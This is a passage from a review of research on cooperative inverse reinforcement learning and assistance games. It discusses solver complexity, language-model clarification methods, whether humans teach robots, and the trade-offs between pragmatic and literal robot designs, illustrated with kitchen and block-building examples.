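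The 2018 method's running time is still exponential in the number of human actions. A two-turn CIRL game can include the button problem, with the human pressing a button on the first turn and the robot cooking on the second. An exact solver that was fast on every CIRL game would therefore also solve maximum coverage quickly, and maximum coverage is NP-hard. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on the number of recipes, but no better update can make the remaining running time small in every game unless P = NP.

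Some games are still easy to solve. The button problem is hard only when there are fewer buttons than tastes, since otherwise each taste could have its own button. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games they can solve exactly because one human action is enough to reveal the goal.

Other games are harder because the human, like the assistant, does not see everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies this case, in which an assistant can take actions that leave the human with less information about the state. The modified update does not apply there because it computes her best action separately for each state, which requires her to know the current state.

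### Assistants that use language

A human who uses language has a practically unlimited supply of signals, but a planner can no longer list all the messages and goals. According to Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, this rules out both the 2018 solvers and AssistanceZero. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few things the user might want and judge how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is enough to justify asking.

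Suppose the robot in the kitchen example can ask the human which meal they want. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the sandwich and has time to make either meal. If the right meal is worth 1 and the wrong meal 0, starting on the sandwich has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first has a value of 1 minus the penalty for asking. The robot should therefore ask if the penalty is below 0.4.

On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The users were themselves language models. Like AssistanceZero, REVOIR plans against a fixed model of the user, but it plans only one step ahead. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a method that plans further ahead with a tree search over beliefs, much as POMCP does. The method simulates the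 user's replies by looking up attributes in a list of candidates, which keeps the amount of computation low but requires such a list.

Another option is to train the assistant in simulated conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested a similar arrangement on small models and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a language model that only role-played a user brought no measurable benefit, and people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the simulated user had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

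*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids having to infer the user's goal. It trains coding assistants to increase what the user can do next, whatever she intends to build, for example by writing routine code.

Working out what a user wants remains difficult for language models. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the user wanted a toy excavator. The models could ask questions before picking the intended task from 15 candidates. On average they succeeded 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. People reached 48% in a study in the same setting. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and stronger ones have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. A common failure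 was choosing too soon, and the GPT-5.4 models typically did so after one or two turns.

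## Do people teach the robot, and should it assume that they do?

In the best solutions to CIRL games, the human chooses actions partly to show the robot her goal. Researchers call such a human *pedagogic* and a robot that expects this behavior *pragmatic*. A *literal* human pursues her goal as if alone, and a *literal* robot assumes that she does, as in standard IRL. Fisac and colleagues brought the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot into CIRL from research on how people teach each other.

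Her choice and the robot's interpretation of it each depend on the other. In simplified form:

π_H(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(a_H, b′; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | θ) · b(θ)

The top line is the Boltzmann-rational choice from Eq. 4, and the bottom line is Bayes' rule, which updates the robot's belief from b to b′ after it sees the human's action. Fisac and colleagues look for a *fixed point*, where the human's rule for choosing actions and the robot's rule for interpreting them each follow from the other. The 2018 update avoids this circular dependence because each robot plan already includes a response to every human action.

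A game can have several fixed points. In an example from the 2017 paper, the human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. If the robot matches the colours, a human with β = 5 presses the matching button 99.3% of the time, which confirms the robot's interpretation. The reverse code, in which each button means the other colour, works just as well. There is also a useless fixed point, in which the robot ignores the buttons and the human therefore presses them at random. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the code that seems most natural, but their algorithm does not model how people do this.

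In games with four recipes, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot made the right meal 97% of the time at β = 5, compared with 46% for the literal pair. At β = 2.5 the figures were 70% and 38%. At β = 1 they were 29% and 24%, about what a team would achieve by always cooking the same recipe. Teaching helps only if the human chooses her actions carefully enough for the robot to infer the recipe from them.

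These figures compare whole pairs, so they do not separate the value of the human's teaching from the value of the robot's interpretation. In one scenario from the same paper, only the interpretation mattered. The robot wrongly believed the human wanted salad, and she waited on the second turn instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot inferred from this that she wanted soup. A literal robot saw the same actions and made the wrong meal.

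### Teaching in the simulated kitchen

The faster solver let Malik and colleagues study how the players communicate in the kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. In the optimal solution they describe, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, and the team always makes the right meal. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the literal pair failed up to half the time.

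Malik and colleagues describe waiting as pure signalling, because it adds nothing to the sandwich, and argue that picking an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. But in the two-turn game that illustrated Eq. 3, picking bread is also optimal and signals a sandwich equally well.

Waiting does have one advantage over bread, which is that it makes soup impossible, since soup takes four units and the players have only four moves in all. The robot can then safely make bread whatever it believed before. Tomatoes rule out a sandwich just as clearly, because nobody can take them back out. Bread leaves both meals possible, so it works as a signal only if the robot correctly assumes that she would have used tomatoes to ask for soup.

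To find out how much each player affects the result, Malik and colleagues paired four simulated humans with four robots in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Each robot followed a plan made for one of the four humans. The table gives the share of games in which the team made the right meal. The humans who make mistakes are Boltzmann-rational.

| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, no mistakes | Robot expects pedagogic, mistakes | Robot expects literal, no mistakes | Robot expects literal, mistakes | Average |
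| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.754 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, mistakes | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.91 |
| Literal, no mistakes | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Literal, mistakes | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

Most of the gain came from the human's teaching, which raised average success from 0.70 to 0.94 when she made no mistakes and from 0.41 to 0.91 when she did. The robot's model of her made almost no difference, except that a robot that assumed a literal human who makes mistakes did worse with pedagogic humans. The model probably mattered little because good signals in this kitchen, such as tomatoes, physically rule out other meals, so even a literal robot understands them. A follow-up with ten simulated humans, half of them biased towards waiting, had similar results.

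A more basic objection to relying on optimal teaching is that people may be unable to do it. In a game with a few spare moves, the best solution may be for the human to use her actions as a code for θ. With four actions to choose from, two moves can identify any of 16 recipes, and the robot then knows the reward. But a person who could do this could have written down the reward in the first place, and we have robots learn rewards because people can't. People are often unaware of some of their own preferences, so they may have no complete θ to send. This objection applies mainly to the human's half of the solution, because a robot can still learn from people who reveal what they want without meaning to.

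### Teaching by real people

People teach through their actions when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had 60 people move through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, and participants knew which colours were safe. Some just played for points. The others knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

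People who were showing took detours through several safe colours and went back and forth between them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just playing. A standard IRL algorithm also recovered the rewards better from the showing group's moves, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching. This result agrees with the 2018 table. However, the learner was a person rather than a robot, and steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so people could teach without reducing their earnings. Both groups earned about the same from their own moves.

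Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with a virtual robot and 12 participants aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant played two-turn kitchen games with two, three, four and five recipes, once with a robot planned by CIRL and once with one planned by IRL. The researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

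Across all the games, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was significantly better only with five recipes, where each robot played just 12 games. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot, 9 found it easier to work with, and it got higher ratings on every scale, including trust and fluency. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with either robot.

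Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" in the main text but claim "strong evidence" for CIRL in the appendix. The cautious description fits better, because participants knew which robot was the student, and this may have affected their ratings. Also, the evidence that they taught the robot is their own account, given after instructions that mentioned teaching.

Larger experiments have since found that people change their behaviour when an AI system will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. WashU, the researchers' university, reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. It says participants who thought they were training an AI were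 more likely to seek a fair share even when it cost them money. So some people accept a loss that could be a form of teaching, as the human does in the paperclip example.

Their motives are less clear, because participants kept behaving this way after they learned that their choices no longer trained the AI. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggested that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A pragmatic robot that treated every such choice as deliberate teaching would infer too much from them.

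People may also want to keep a system from learning. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants changed their behaviour when they believed this would get them better recommendations. In a survey about the platforms they used in daily life, some said they acted to help the algorithm and some said they acted to hide information from it. CIRL gives the human no reason to hide information, because both players want the same thing and the human always gains if the robot knows more about it.

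Even willing teachers do not all use the same method. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning to clean a room and to push a box of medication, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included praise and punishment, corrections, demonstrations, and information such as a map. Some people said they would deliberately hold back and let the robot continue alone. In the kitchen example, holding back signals that the person wants a sandwich, so a robot whose plan assumes that code would misunderstand them. The participants only answered a questionnaire, though, and did not teach a robot.

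### Which mistake costs more?

A robot's designer often cannot know whether a user will teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does more harm, and proved that a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic humans, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic robots, and U the reward that a pair earns. Then:

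U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with her.
- H₁ teaches the literal robot R₀, and by definition does at least as well with it as H₀ does.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with her.

The 2018 table fits this ranking when the human makes mistakes and the robot expects them, with scores of 0.969, 0.752, 0.484 and 0.409. When she makes none, two scores are out of order: with the literal human, the pragmatic robot scored 0.743 and the literal robot 0.698. This is probably noise, since the literal robot is supposed to be the best response to that human, and with 200 games per pair, chance would often produce a gap of 0.045.

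Which robot to build depends on how many people teach and how serious each error is, not only on the ranking. In the table's games with mistakes, the pragmatic robot gains 0.217 if the human is pedagogic and loses 0.075 if she is literal. It therefore does better on average if more than about 26% of users teach.

Milli and Dragan's results with real behaviour were less favourable to the pragmatic robot. They gave both robots the moves from the coloured-tile experiment and had them guess which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was the true one. With the people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, although it should have done better. The difference was not significant.

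Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the pedagogic model predicts. That model described 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just playing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Reward-based models also predicted people poorly in Minecraft, in the work on AssistanceZero.

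A better model of people may not fix this. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. Their small example of how this can happen also works with recipes. Suppose that of three people who want a sandwich, two wait and one picks bread, and that of six who want soup, two pick bread and four pick tomatoes. Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B wrongly predicts that people who want soup pick bread two thirds of the time and tomatoes one third.

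Model A makes the observed moves four times as likely as model B does. But if the robot starts from even odds and sees someone pick bread, model A gives a 50% chance that the person wants soup, while model B gives 67%. Two of the three people who picked bread wanted soup, so the worse model of behaviour gives the better inference. This happens because the robot's starting odds are also wrong, since twice as many people in this group want soup as want the sandwich. With the right odds, model A gives 67% too. Correcting one error in the robot's assumptions can therefore make its guesses worse if another error remains.

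Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic robot gives people more control. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to add. The human goes first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If she wants A and puts her block at the side, a literal robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time. Its belief in A therefore rises from b to only

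b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the new belief is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she starts on top instead, the robot also completes B. She cannot get shape A whenever b is below one third.

This cap does not apply to a pragmatic robot. It reasons that a person who wanted B would put her block on top, where even a literal robot could not misunderstand it, so a block at the side must mean A. Its belief in A approaches 1 as the person's assumed rate of mistakes approaches zero.

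The same example also shows what the pragmatic robot can lose. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block costs 1. If 20% of users want A and the robot knows this, the rewards that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give lead to these average scores:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, so the reply does not refute their proof. The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of users teach. If 10% of users want A, the threshold rises to 78%. The argument for the pragmatic robot is strongest if the designer cares most about users with unusual goals. Users who want A never get it from a literal robot, whereas everyone can get the shape they want from a pragmatic one if they know how it will interpret their first block.

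Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also prove that, in some games, one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies. The designer starts with a literal robot, works out how a human would best teach it, and then works out the best robot for that human. One round is enough if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, because teaching reduces the reward by 0.02. They tested the method only in calculations on the block example, without human participants, so it is unknown whether people would find these signals by themselves.

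As another approach, Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach. People can also learn to teach better. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, gave novices guidance on how to demonstrate a movement skill to a robot. The robot's learning performance improved by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not practised.

The robot can also provide some of this guidance. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a learner that tracks what its teacher believes about it and gives feedback when those beliefs seem wrong. People taught this learner more informatively and tended to succeed sooner, though they did not necessarily notice they were teaching it better.
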